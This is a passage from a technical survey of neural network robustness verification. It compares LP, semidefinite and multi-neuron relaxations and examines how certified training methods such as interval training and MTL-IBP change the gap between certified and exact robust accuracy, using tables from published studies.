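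The field currently relies on conventions to settle borderline cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that the organisers generally don't know the right answer to an instance in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof of robustness and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. If it violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001 in the outputs, the tool still earns its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

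## How much of the gap comes from the LP relaxation itself

A fast verifier can fail on a robust input for two reasons. It may solve the relaxed problem only approximately, or the relaxation may be too loose for even an exact solution to prove robustness. Both occur in the running example, where Fast-Lin's bound is 1.5ε below the true smallest margin. Using a single fixed lower line per neuron accounts for 0.5ε of this error, and the triangle relaxation accounts for the remaining ε.

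More computing power can remove the shortcuts but not the looseness of the triangles. Measuring how much each contributes to the gap on a real network requires both the exact LP bound and the exact answer. Salman and colleagues computed both for several MNIST networks. They also proved that a large family of verifiers can never do better than the LP bound.

### Why primal and dual methods meet the same limit

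The family consists of layer-wise relaxations, which keep the affine layers exact and enclose each activation function between a convex function below and a concave function above. Examples include Fast-Lin, CROWN and the LP bound, which are primal methods, meaning they work directly with the neurons' values.

Dual methods instead assign a number called a multiplier to each equation that describes the network. They allow violations of these equations but add each violation, times its multiplier, to the objective. For any choice of multipliers, the minimum of the resulting problem is a valid lower bound on the margin, so a dual verifier can stop early and still have a sound result. Wong and Kolter's method computes its multipliers from a formula in one backward pass, and better multipliers would give a tighter bound.

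A dual method published by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues in 2018 prices the network's actual equations, with real ReLUs in place of triangles. It might seem able to beat the LP bound for that reason, but it cannot. Once every equation has a price, the minimisation breaks up into separate problems for each neuron. For a ReLU with limits l and u, the problem is to find the z in that interval that minimises

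μz − λ · ReLU(z),

where μ and λ are multipliers. This expression is linear in z and in the output h = ReLU(z). A linear function on a triangle reaches its minimum at a corner, and the corners of the ReLU's triangle, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), all lie on the graph of the ReLU itself. Minimising over the real ReLU therefore gives the same value as minimising over the triangle. Salman and colleagues also prove that the best multipliers for the relaxed problem give exactly the LP bound, so primal and dual methods stop at the same point.

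The theorem takes the limits l and u as given. A verifier that gets tighter limits another way, for example by solving a small MILP for each neuron, can get a better bound from the same triangle relaxation.

### Computing the limit

Salman and colleagues call the full calculation LP-ALL. Like Ehlers's method, it solves linear programs to bound every hidden neuron, then one more for each rival class. They compare it with LP-GREEDY, which is Wong and Kolter's algorithm and produces the same bounds as Fast-Lin. An intermediate version, LP-LAST, takes the hidden neurons' bounds from LP-GREEDY and solves only the final linear programs exactly.

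LP-ALL is far too slow for everyday use. Verifying ten images on a network of 10,000 neurons would require solving roughly 100,000 linear programs, which would take about 11 days at ten seconds each. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so a cluster can process them in parallel. The experiments ran on 1,000 machines and used more than 22 CPU-years in total.

The clearest results come from a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, which the researchers trained adversarially with PGD at three radii. They verified each version on the MNIST test set at its own training radius. The MILP solver had a one-hour limit and timed out on some images, so the exact robust error is known only as a range. Subtracting LP-ALL's certified error from LP-GREEDY's gives the part of the gap due to the shortcuts, and subtracting the exact error from LP-ALL's gives the part due to the relaxation.

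| Radius | Exact robust error | LP-ALL certified error | LP-GREEDY certified error | Cost of shortcuts (points) | Cost of relaxation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% | 3.36 | 4.26–5.86 |
| 0.05 | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% | 9.80 | 11.91–17.18 |
| 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% | 9.75 | 27.22–45.34 |

The relaxation accounts for more than half of the gap in every row. Its share is between 56% and 64% at radius 0.03, about the same at 0.05, and between 74% and 82% at 0.1. The uncertainty comes entirely from the MILP timeouts, since the part of the gap due to the shortcuts doesn't depend on the exact answer. Each row describes a differently trained network, so the table does not isolate the effect of the radius. The proportions also don't hold for every kind of training. On networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, the relaxation added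 less than 3 points to the gap.

The part of the gap attributed to the relaxation here includes its effect on the hidden neurons' limits. LP-ALL also uses triangles to compute those limits, so tighter limits from an exact method would reduce this part of the gap without any change to the final linear program.

### The "1.5 to 5 times" figure

Salman and colleagues also report that the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for MNIST networks trained normally or adversarially, and 1.5 to 2 times for CIFAR-10 networks. The range of 1.5 to 5 is often quoted as the ratio of the true robust radius to the certified one. But PGD can miss closer adversarial examples, so its radius is an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, and the ratio may overstate the looseness. The sample was also very small, with ten MNIST images and ten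 CIFAR-10 images, because LP-ALL takes so much computation.

On a small convolutional network trained adversarially for MNIST, the mean certified radius was 0.073 with LP-GREEDY, 0.077 with LP-LAST and 0.086 with LP-ALL. PGD's mean radius was 0.155. Removing all the shortcuts closed about 15% of the gap between LP-GREEDY and PGD. The true mean distortion lies between 0.086 and 0.155, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the remaining gap comes from looseness in the LP bound and how much from PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

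Most of the improvement in this case came from tighter bounds on the hidden neurons rather than from solving the final linear program exactly. But the search for the LP-LAST and LP-ALL radii stopped at a precision of 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius, so LP-LAST's 5% advantage here is no larger than the search could resolve.

### Where the relaxation loses information

Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness in the relaxed problem. One is that it relaxes each layer over a box, as if the inputs to different ReLUs could take any combination of values within their limits. In the running example, the inputs to h₁ and h₂ are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each ranges from −2ε to 2ε, but together they satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2ε, so the possible pairs form a diamond with half the area of the box.

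Salman and colleagues prove that, over a box, the convex hull of a layer of ReLUs is just the individual triangles put together, so treating h₁ and h₂ jointly would gain nothing if z₁ and z₂ could vary independently. The extra constraint that makes the example exact, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + ε, is valid only because z₁ and z₂ are confined to the diamond. It fails at the corner of the box where z₁ = z₂ = 2ε, because the left side would be 4ε and the right side 3ε.

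Looseness also accumulates from layer to layer, because the limits for each layer depend on the relaxation of earlier ones. Take ε = 1 and add a second-layer neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2.5) to the example. The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2, so this neuron is always inactive. But the triangles allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 3, which puts the upper limit on the neuron's input at 0.5. The verifier then treats the neuron as unstable and relaxes it with another triangle, which adds more error in the next layer.

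The remaining source is the triangle itself, which loses something for every unstable neuron. Branch-and-bound addresses this by splitting on the neuron's sign.

These sources overlap, so we cannot assign each a fixed share of the gap. In the original example, replacing the box with the diamond removes the whole remaining error of ε, and so does splitting on the signs of z₁ and z₂.

### A wider view of one neuron

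A relaxation that considers a neuron's inputs separately, and not only their weighted sum, gives a tighter region than the triangle. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the tightest convex region for a neuron h = ReLU(w·x + b) when each input has its own bounds.

For each input xᵢ, let Lᵢ be the end of its range that makes the weighted sum smaller and Uᵢ the end that makes it larger. Pick a set I of inputs, put those at their L ends and all others at their U ends, and call the resulting sum, including b, ℓ(I). Whenever ℓ(I) is at least zero but would become negative if one more input k moved to its L end, the following inequality holds:

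h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (x_k − L_k)/(U_k − L_k),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. Together with h ≥ 0, h ≥ w·x + b and the limits on the inputs, these inequalities describe the convex hull exactly.

For h₁ in the running example, the set I = {x₁} with k = x₂ has ℓ(I) = −ε + ε = 0, which gives h₁ ≤ x₁ + ε. Exchanging the two inputs gives h₁ ≤ x₂ + ε. At x₁ = ε and x₂ = −ε, the triangle's upper bound on h₁ is ε, and the second inequality lowers this bound to 0, the true value. For a neuron with n inputs, the triangle's excess over the new region can grow in proportion to n.

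A neuron can have exponentially many of these inequalities, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use this fast search in two verifiers. OptC2V solves the ordinary linear program, then runs three rounds of adding each neuron's most violated inequality and solving again. FastC2V begins with CROWN's lines and backward substitution. It then works forward from the resulting worst-case input, swaps in a new upper line wherever an inequality is violated, and repeats the backward pass.

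They tested both on the first 1,000 test images for each of seven networks, leaving out images that the network misclassified. They had no exact answers, but the number of images that survived a gradient attack with many restarts is an upper bound on the number of robust ones. The table also includes results for kPoly, a verifier by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues that relaxes several neurons of a layer jointly, taken from its developers' paper.

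| Network | LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | Survived attack | Part of LP's shortfall closed by OptC2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 842 | at least 36% |
| MNIST 9×100 | 223 | 269 | 384 | 369 | 820 | at least 27% |
| MNIST 6×200 | 344 | 477 | 601 | 574 | 901 | at least 46% |
| MNIST 9×200 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 911 | at least 37% |
| MNIST small convolutional | 242 | 274 | 436 | 347 | 746 | at least 38% |
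| MNIST large convolutional | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 831 | at least 32% |
| CIFAR-10 small convolutional | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 482 | at least 23% |

The last column divides the number of additional images that OptC2V certified by the largest number of robust images that LP could have missed. On the first network, OptC2V certified 228 more images than LP, which missed at most 641. If some of the images that survived the attack are not robust, LP missed fewer than this maximum, and OptC2V closed a larger share of the shortfall.

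FastC2V certified more images than the full linear program (LP) on six of the seven networks, so one well-chosen upper line per neuron can evidently certify more than an exact LP solution with the standard triangle relaxation. FastC2V was also much faster, taking 57 seconds per image on the 9×200 network, where LP took 47 minutes. OptC2V took between 1.2 and about 4 times as long as LP.

### Several neurons at once

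kPoly and OptC2V certified similar numbers of images on most of the networks, although they add different information. kPoly's constraints link neurons in the same layer, whereas each of OptC2V's constraints links one neuron to all of its inputs. In the running example, constraints that link h₁ and h₂ improve the LP bound, but OptC2V's inequalities do not. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

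The comparison with kPoly is only approximate. On the large convolutional network, kPoly certified seven fewer images than the plain linear program. Tighter constraints alone could not cause this, so the implementations must differ in other ways. One known difference is that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set small values in the convolutional networks to zero before running their LP-based methods, to avoid numerical problems.

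### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations can give tighter bounds than the LP limit allows because they track products of neuron values. For input z, a ReLU's output h is the only number that satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last condition is quadratic, and a semidefinite program can relax quadratic conditions while preserving some of the relations between neurons.

For the running example, the effect can be worked out by hand. The condition h(h − z) = 0 is the same as (h − z/2)² = z²/4. Adding this up for h₁ and h₂ gives

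(h₁ − z₁/2)² + (h₂ − z₂/2)² = (z₁² + z₂²)/4 = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 ≤ ε².

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most ε² have a sum of at most √2·ε. Since z₁/2 + z₂/2 = x₁, it follows that h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + √2·ε. Combined with h₃ ≥ x₁, this gives a margin of at least 1.5 − √2·ε, which is also the optimum of the semidefinite program. The certified radius rises from 0.75 under the LP bound to about 1.06, and the true radius is 1.5.

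Salman and colleagues note that the LP bound can be tighter than a semidefinite bound, for instance when a layer has only one neuron.

Salman and colleagues' results include a direct comparison between the two kinds of bound, in a mislabeled row of their table. The row's network is described as adversarially trained, but it is almost certainly the 500-neuron network trained with semidefinite bounds that Tjeng and colleagues tested. The test error, PGD error and both ends of the MILP bracket are identical in the two papers. Salman and colleagues also downloaded their network from a folder named RSL18a, which fits the 2018 paper by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang that the semidefinite-trained network came from. The MILP brackets match even though the stated time limits were 20 minutes and one hour, which suggests that Salman and colleagues copied the earlier figures.

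On this network, the certified error is 67.50% with LP-GREEDY, 60.14% with LP-ALL, and 34.77% with the semidefinite method. The exact robust error is between 14.36% and 27.09%, so the LP relaxation accounts for between 33.05 and 45.78 points of LP-ALL's certified error. The semidefinite method removes 25.37 of those points, or between 55% and 77% of the gap.

This case favours the semidefinite method, because training had adapted the network to that method's bounds and not to linear ones. It is an earlier method than the quadratic relaxation worked out above, and uses semidefinite programming to bound how quickly the network's output can change near the input. The result shows that a network can be fairly easy to certify by one method and very hard by the best possible layer-wise LP, but it doesn't measure how much semidefinite bounds would help on an ordinary network.

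### What no convex relaxation can remove

One could also avoid looseness by finding a different network that computes the same function but for which the relaxation is tighter. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) investigates which functions allow this. Every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be computed by a network for which the triangle relaxation is exact. With two inputs, no such network exists even for the maximum of two numbers.

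The maximum of x₁ and x₂ can be computed by the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the largest output is 1, but the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to be 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, which gives an upper bound of 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every input box. Their proof considers an area around a point where x₁ = x₂, small enough that every ReLU in the network either stays in one state or switches exactly on the line x₁ = x₂. In that area, the network can be replaced by a linear part and one ReLU without loosening its triangle bounds, and this replacement has the same error as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

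The theorem concerns exact bounds, which certification does not require. A network that computes a maximum can still have an accuracy gap of zero if its margins are larger than the error in the bounds.

Treating the ReLU together with both of its inputs solves this case. The inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues include ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which lowers the upper bound to 1. Grouping unstable neurons does not help, because this example has only one.

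Stronger relaxations also have limits. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider an idealised verifier that computes the exact convex hull of each entire layer. For a network with one hidden layer, this verifier finds the exact minimum margin, because the margin is linear in the neurons' values and a linear function over a convex hull reaches its minimum at a point the network can produce. With a second hidden layer, the verifier's bound can be inexact.

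Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons in the first hidden layer, with outputs u₁ and u₂. The network can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair the network can produce. The convex hull of those pairs contains (1, 1), where the expression is 0, so the verifier's lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

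Computing hulls over several layers at once does not remove the problem unless one hull covers the whole network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that if each hull covers at most a fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, the relaxation gives inexact bounds for some network. They build such a network by taking one like the network above and inserting, between its two halves, layers that only copy their input, until no single hull spans both halves. Computing one hull for the whole network would give exact bounds, but that is as hard as the original problem.

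These are worst-case results about specially built networks, so they don't measure how large the remaining gap is on trained ones, but they do mean that a complete verifier needs something besides a convex relaxation, such as branch-and-bound. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that, in the worst case, branch-and-bound never needs more subproblems with whole-layer hulls than with single-neuron relaxations, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. Their count requires exact bounds in every subproblem, but a practical verifier drops a subproblem as soon as its bound is positive. Each hull also takes a lot of computation for a large layer, so fewer subproblems don't necessarily mean a shorter running time.

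## How training changes the gap

Certified training, which means training a network on a verifier's bounds, makes the network more robust and that verifier's bounds on it tighter. The LP relaxation accounted for at least 27 points of the gap on one adversarially trained MNIST network, but for less than 3 points on networks trained with Wong and Kolter's linear bounds.

### Two ways to lower a certified loss

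Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one input this is ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), where mᵢ is the margin against rival class i, so the loss falls as the margins grow. Ordinary training uses the margins at the input itself, and adversarial training uses the margins at a point found by an attack. Certified training uses a verifier's lower bounds on the margins over the whole ball. Each bound equals the true smallest margin minus the margin error, so training can raise the bound by making the network more robust or by reducing the error.

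A small change to the running example separates the two effects. Put a weight a, between 0 and 1, on x₂ in the first two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + a·x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − a·x₂).

The true smallest margin is 1.5 − ε for every such a. The interval bound is 1.5 − 2(1 + a)ε, because interval bounds do not account for x₂ having opposite signs in the two neurons. Reducing a from 1 to 0 therefore doubles the radius that interval bounds certify, from 0.375 to 0.75, without changing the network's true robustness. Training on interval bounds pushes a towards 0, but adversarial training does not, because a has no effect on the margin at the worst point, (ε, 0).

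Interval training can also miss real improvements. Suppose the margin contains c·h₃ instead of h₃, with c between 0 and 1. The true smallest margin is then 1.5 − (2 − c)ε, so a larger c makes the network more robust. But the interval bound sets h₃ to 0, so it does not depend on c.

Mao and colleagues prove a general version of the first effect for deep linear networks. They measure tightness by τ, the ratio of the true output width to the interval width. Raising the radius from zero to ε increases the interval training loss, and under certain conditions, a small gradient step that reduces this increase cannot lower τ. The main condition is that weight changes affect the true widths proportionally less than they affect the interval widths.

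Training can also tighten bounds by making ReLUs stable. Linear relaxations are exact on stable ReLUs. Interval bounds benefit most from inactive neurons, which output exactly 0 and add no width to the next layer.

### Interval-trained networks under an exact verifier

Interval bounds are very loose on an untrained network, so it is hard to train on them from the start. Gowal and colleagues solved this problem by introducing them gradually. They train on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the interval loss, beginning with the ordinary loss alone and a radius of zero. They then slowly raise the radius to its target and the weight of the interval loss to one half. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with this method, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for training with Wong and Kolter's bounds.

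They then checked the trained networks with a MILP solver, allowing ten minutes per image. When the solver timed out, they tried a linear program, and they counted any image still unresolved as not robust. Their MILP error is therefore an upper bound on the exact robust error, and the PGD error is a lower bound. Subtracting each from the interval error gives a range for the gap.

| Dataset and radius | PGD error | MILP error | Interval error | Gap of interval bounds (points) |
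|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% | 0.69–0.81 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 3.90% | 4.48% | 4.53% | 0.05–0.63 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% | 0.16–2.09 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 15.01% | 0.13–4.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% | 5.90–10.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% | 0.48–3.21 |

On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the interval error was 39.35% and the MILP error 37.60% at radius 0.01, so the gap was at least 1.75 percentage points.

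At radius 0.1 on MNIST, interval bounds fell less than one percentage point short of exact robust accuracy, while the LP bound, which takes much more computation, fell at least 27 points short on the adversarially trained network. The architectures also differ, but a difference this large is hard to explain without the difference in training.

Gowal and colleagues describe the interval and MILP results as surprisingly close, which is true at the lower ends of these ranges but less certain at the upper ends. They give timeout counts only for a small network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, on which the solver left 58 of 10,000 images unresolved at radius 0.3. If timeouts were equally rare on the interval-trained networks, most of the difference between PGD and MILP error came from PGD missing adversarial examples that exist, and the true gaps are near the lower ends of the ranges.

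They also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, scaled down to 64 × 64 pixels. At radius 1/255, the interval error was 93.87% and the PGD error was 90.88%. The network was too large for an exact verifier, but these figures limit the gap to 2.99 points. Since at most 9.12% of the images were robust, interval bounds may have failed to certify up to a third of the robust images.

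### Training for stable ReLUs

Certified training adapts a network to one kind of bound, and other verifiers may not benefit. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) cites an early example. Raghunathan and colleagues tried their semidefinite certificate on a network trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, and Wong and Kolter's certificate on a network trained with the semidefinite one. Each method certified fewer than 10% of the images. The figure may depend on the implementation, since Salman and colleagues' greedy linear bounds later certified about a third of the images on what appears to be the semidefinite-trained network.

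Xiao and colleagues wanted networks that would be easier for any exact verifier, so they trained for stable ReLUs instead of for a particular certificate. For each ReLU with limits l and u, they add the following term to the adversarial training loss:

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative for an unstable ReLU and positive for one that is strictly active or inactive over the ball. The term is close to 1 when the ReLU is unstable and both limits are far from zero, and it falls towards −1 as the ReLU becomes clearly stable. The limits l and u come from interval arithmetic, which never classifies an unstable ReLU as stable.

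Before adding this term, they simplified the networks in other ways. They used an ℓ₁ penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, to make many weights nearly zero, then removed the smallest ones. They also replaced ReLUs that were nearly always on or nearly always off across the training images. The table gives the results on MNIST at radius 0.1. The last column is the lowest upper bound on exact robust accuracy from either PGD or the MILP solver.

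| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Proved robust | Could be robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19.00% | 96.00% |
| + ℓ₁ penalty and weight pruning | 98.99% | 503 | 89.13% | 94.93% |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 278 | 91.58% | 94.45% |
| + stability term | 98.68% | 101 | 94.33% | 94.38% |

The first row covers only 100 images, with an hour for each, because verification was slow. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images with a two-minute limit. Over the four rows, the exact bracket narrows from 77 points to 0.05 points, and test accuracy falls by about half a point.

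These figures describe the exact verifier's workload, not an incomplete verifier's gap. The effect on interval bounds was more mixed. In the third layer of the network trained without the stability term, interval bounds left about 70 ReLUs classed as unstable, compared with about 32 under the exact verifier's tighter bounds. With the stability term, the counts were about 34 and 15. Adding the term roughly halved the number of ReLUs wrongly classed as unstable, but interval bounds still gave more than twice as many unstable ReLUs as the exact verifier.

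Stability can also reduce robustness. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, adding the stability term raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but lowered the upper bound on the share that could be robust from 31.28% to 22.74%. The new network was therefore much easier to verify, but it may have been less robust. Its test accuracy was also lower, at 40.45% compared with 50.69%.

### What tight interval bounds cost

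Mao and colleagues explain why networks with tight interval bounds tend to be less accurate. If no weight is zero, the same-sign condition for exact interval bounds on a two-layer linear network restricts how different outputs can depend on the inputs. For example, if two pixels both raise the score for "3", they must either both raise or both lower the score for "8". With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the overall matrix can be chosen freely, which is 19 of 100 when d = 10.

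To see how much tightness training methods produce in practice, they compared five of them on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10:

- PGD is adversarial training with no verifier bounds.
- COLT runs attacks inside a relaxation of the hidden layers, and uses no interval bounds.
- IBP-R adds a weak penalty based on interval bounds to adversarial training.
- SABR finds an adversarial point, then computes interval bounds over a small box around it.
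- IBP computes interval bounds over the whole ball.

| Training method, radius 2/255 | τ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Ordinary accuracy falls steadily as τ rises. Certified accuracy is highest for IBP-R, whose interval bounds are about 30 times as wide as the true output ranges. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so small differences between these rows and the others may be due to differences in set-up.

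SABR allows a more controlled comparison because the experimenter can vary λ, which sets the radius of its small box to λε. SABR is equivalent to interval training at λ = 1 and adversarial training at λ = 0. On a seven-layer network, reducing λ from 1 lowered τ and improved both ordinary and certified accuracy until λ reached about 0.4, where τ fell below 0.5. Mao and colleagues also found that τ depended mainly on the size of the small box, not on the radius at which the network was meant to be robust.

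A stronger verifier can still certify a network with low τ. In the earlier two-layer linear example, τ is only 1/2 because intervals miss the cancellation of x₂, but linear bounds keep track of x₂ and are exact. Linear bounds are also exact for a ReLU network whose neurons are all stable over the ball, so such a network can be easy to certify with CROWN even if its τ is very low. Branch-and-bound can handle a modest number of unstable neurons. In these cases, forcing the network to avoid all cancellation reduces accuracy and is not necessary for certification.

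### The same networks under three verifiers

The clearest evidence comes from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that trains networks with many methods in one code base and tunes each method in the same way. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, *CTBENCH* used three verifiers to certify each seven-layer network. The first, which needs the least computation, uses interval bounds alone. The second, CROWN-IBP, bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and the margin with a CROWN backward pass. The third, MN-BaB, is a complete verifier that combines branch-and-bound with relaxations of several neurons at once. It had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and ran only on images that the other two had not certified.

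The table includes several more training methods. CROWN-IBP trains networks with the bounds of the verifier of the same name. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of a PGD loss and an interval loss, and here the interval loss had a weight of only 0.01.

| Training method | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Survived attack | Ordinary accuracy |
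|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 67.49% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 67.60% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 74.44% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 77.86% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% | 77.05% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 78.82% |

Exact robust accuracy lies between the share of images that MN-BaB certified and the share that survived attack, so each gap is given as a range. Interval bounds have a gap of 1.8 to 1.9 points on the interval-trained network and 63.8 to 67.1 points on the MTL-IBP network, where they fail to certify about 99% of the robust images. CROWN-IBP bounds certify more images on the MTL-IBP network, but their gap is still 41.1 to 44.4 points.

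The choice of verifier therefore reverses the ranking of the training methods. More than 64% of images are provably robust on the MTL-IBP network, compared with at most 56.10% on the interval-trained one. With interval bounds alone, however, interval training appears to be by far the best method and MTL-IBP the worst. Certifying the MTL-IBP network took about 75 hours, or 27 seconds per test image, roughly twice as long as certifying the interval-trained network.

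MN-BaB probably succeeds on the MTL-IBP network because few of its neurons are unstable. In the CTBENCH experiments, Mao and colleagues fed random points from each ball into the networks and counted the neurons that switched between on and off. This count gives a lower limit on the share of unstable neurons, and interval bounds give an upper limit. The share was between 0.97% and 1.26% for interval training and between 1.53% and 3.42% for MTL-IBP. Even a small amount of interval loss seems to keep nearly all neurons stable, although it leaves plenty of cancellation that interval bounds cannot capture.

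The interval gap in CTBENCH is also smaller than the gap of at least 5.9 points that Gowal and colleagues measured after interval training for the same dataset and radius. One likely reason is that Gowal and colleagues gave the ordinary loss half the weight at the end of training, while the CTBENCH network used only the interval loss. The architecture and several other training details also differed, so interval training does not correspond to one fixed gap.

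Tuning also affects comparisons between methods. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of interval training at 2/255 from the previously reported 52.85% to 55.99%. MTL-IBP also improved, but its lead over interval training shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points.

CTBENCH networks with higher τ tended to have lower certified accuracy at the smaller of the two radii tested on each dataset. The pattern was much less clear at the larger radii.

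### Certified accuracy against attack accuracy

Papers on certified training often report only the result from a complete verifier and the share of images that survive attack. In CTBENCH these are 55.99% and 56.10% for interval training, and 64.41% and 67.69% for MTL-IBP. The complete verifier refines its bounds until it finds an answer or runs out of time, so the difference between the two figures consists of robust images that it could not settle in time and vulnerable images on which the attack failed. The difference is therefore not a measure of looseness.

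A small difference narrows down exact robust accuracy, to a range 0.11 points wide for the interval-trained network. But it does not show that a verifier that uses little compute would do well. For MTL-IBP, the difference is 3.28 points, while the interval gap on the same network is about 20 times as large.

A second complete verifier, OVAL, gives nearly the same results as MN-BaB. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, both certified the same 6,436 of 10,000 images, and only 15 others were certified by just one of them. The reported certified accuracies therefore depend little on which of the two is used. Since both rely on branch-and-bound with similar bounds, their agreement does not mean that the remaining images are vulnerable.

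Large differences are much harder to interpret. On the CTBENCH network trained with PGD, 72.41% of images were still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but the reported certified accuracy is about 0%. The certified accuracy is based on the first ten test images, none of which MN-BaB certified within 1,000 seconds. Even if MN-BaB could certify a quarter of all test images, it would certify none of ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time.

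A larger test supports a figure near zero. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran OVAL on the first 500 test images for a similar adversarially trained network, with up to 600 seconds per image. OVAL certified six images (1.2%), while 73.26% of the test set survived AutoAttack. The verifier clearly failed, but exact robust accuracy could still be almost anywhere between the two figures. The comparison also does not show how much of the failure came from loose initial bounds and how much from the time needed to search the remaining cases.

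Some adversarially trained networks are easier to certify than this. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, De Palma's adversarially trained network had a certified accuracy of 17.4% on the first 500 images at radius 1/255. On the whole test set, 34.17% of images survived attack.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Most of these methods train on intervals instead of tighter bounds, even though a strong verifier will check the network in the end. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) investigates why. It compares five kinds of bounds, using each for both training and certification. It measures tightness separately, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for an ordinarily trained network, where a larger area means tighter bounds. The certified accuracies below are for a convolutional network on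 MNIST at radius 0.3.

| Bounds | Tightness on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox method uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact linear expressions for stable ones. Its bounds are always at least as tight as interval bounds, yet training with it produces a network with lower certified accuracy than training with intervals does.

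With a perfect optimiser, training with a strictly tighter method would certify at least as many images as training with interval bounds, because for any given weights the tighter method certifies every image that interval bounds do. When training with the tighter method certifies fewer images, the optimiser must therefore be failing to find the best weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to the shape of the loss that the tighter bounds produce.

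Some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. For example, suppose a network computes 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a trainable weight. Its smallest output is 1 for every w between −1 and 1. CROWN uses a lower line of slope 0 when w is at or below zero and a line of slope 1 when w is above zero, so its lower bound on the output drops from 1 to about 0 as w rises past zero. The gradient just before this point does not reflect the jump, so gradient descent can step into a much worse region and stay there. The hBox bounds have a similar problem when a ReLU becomes stable.

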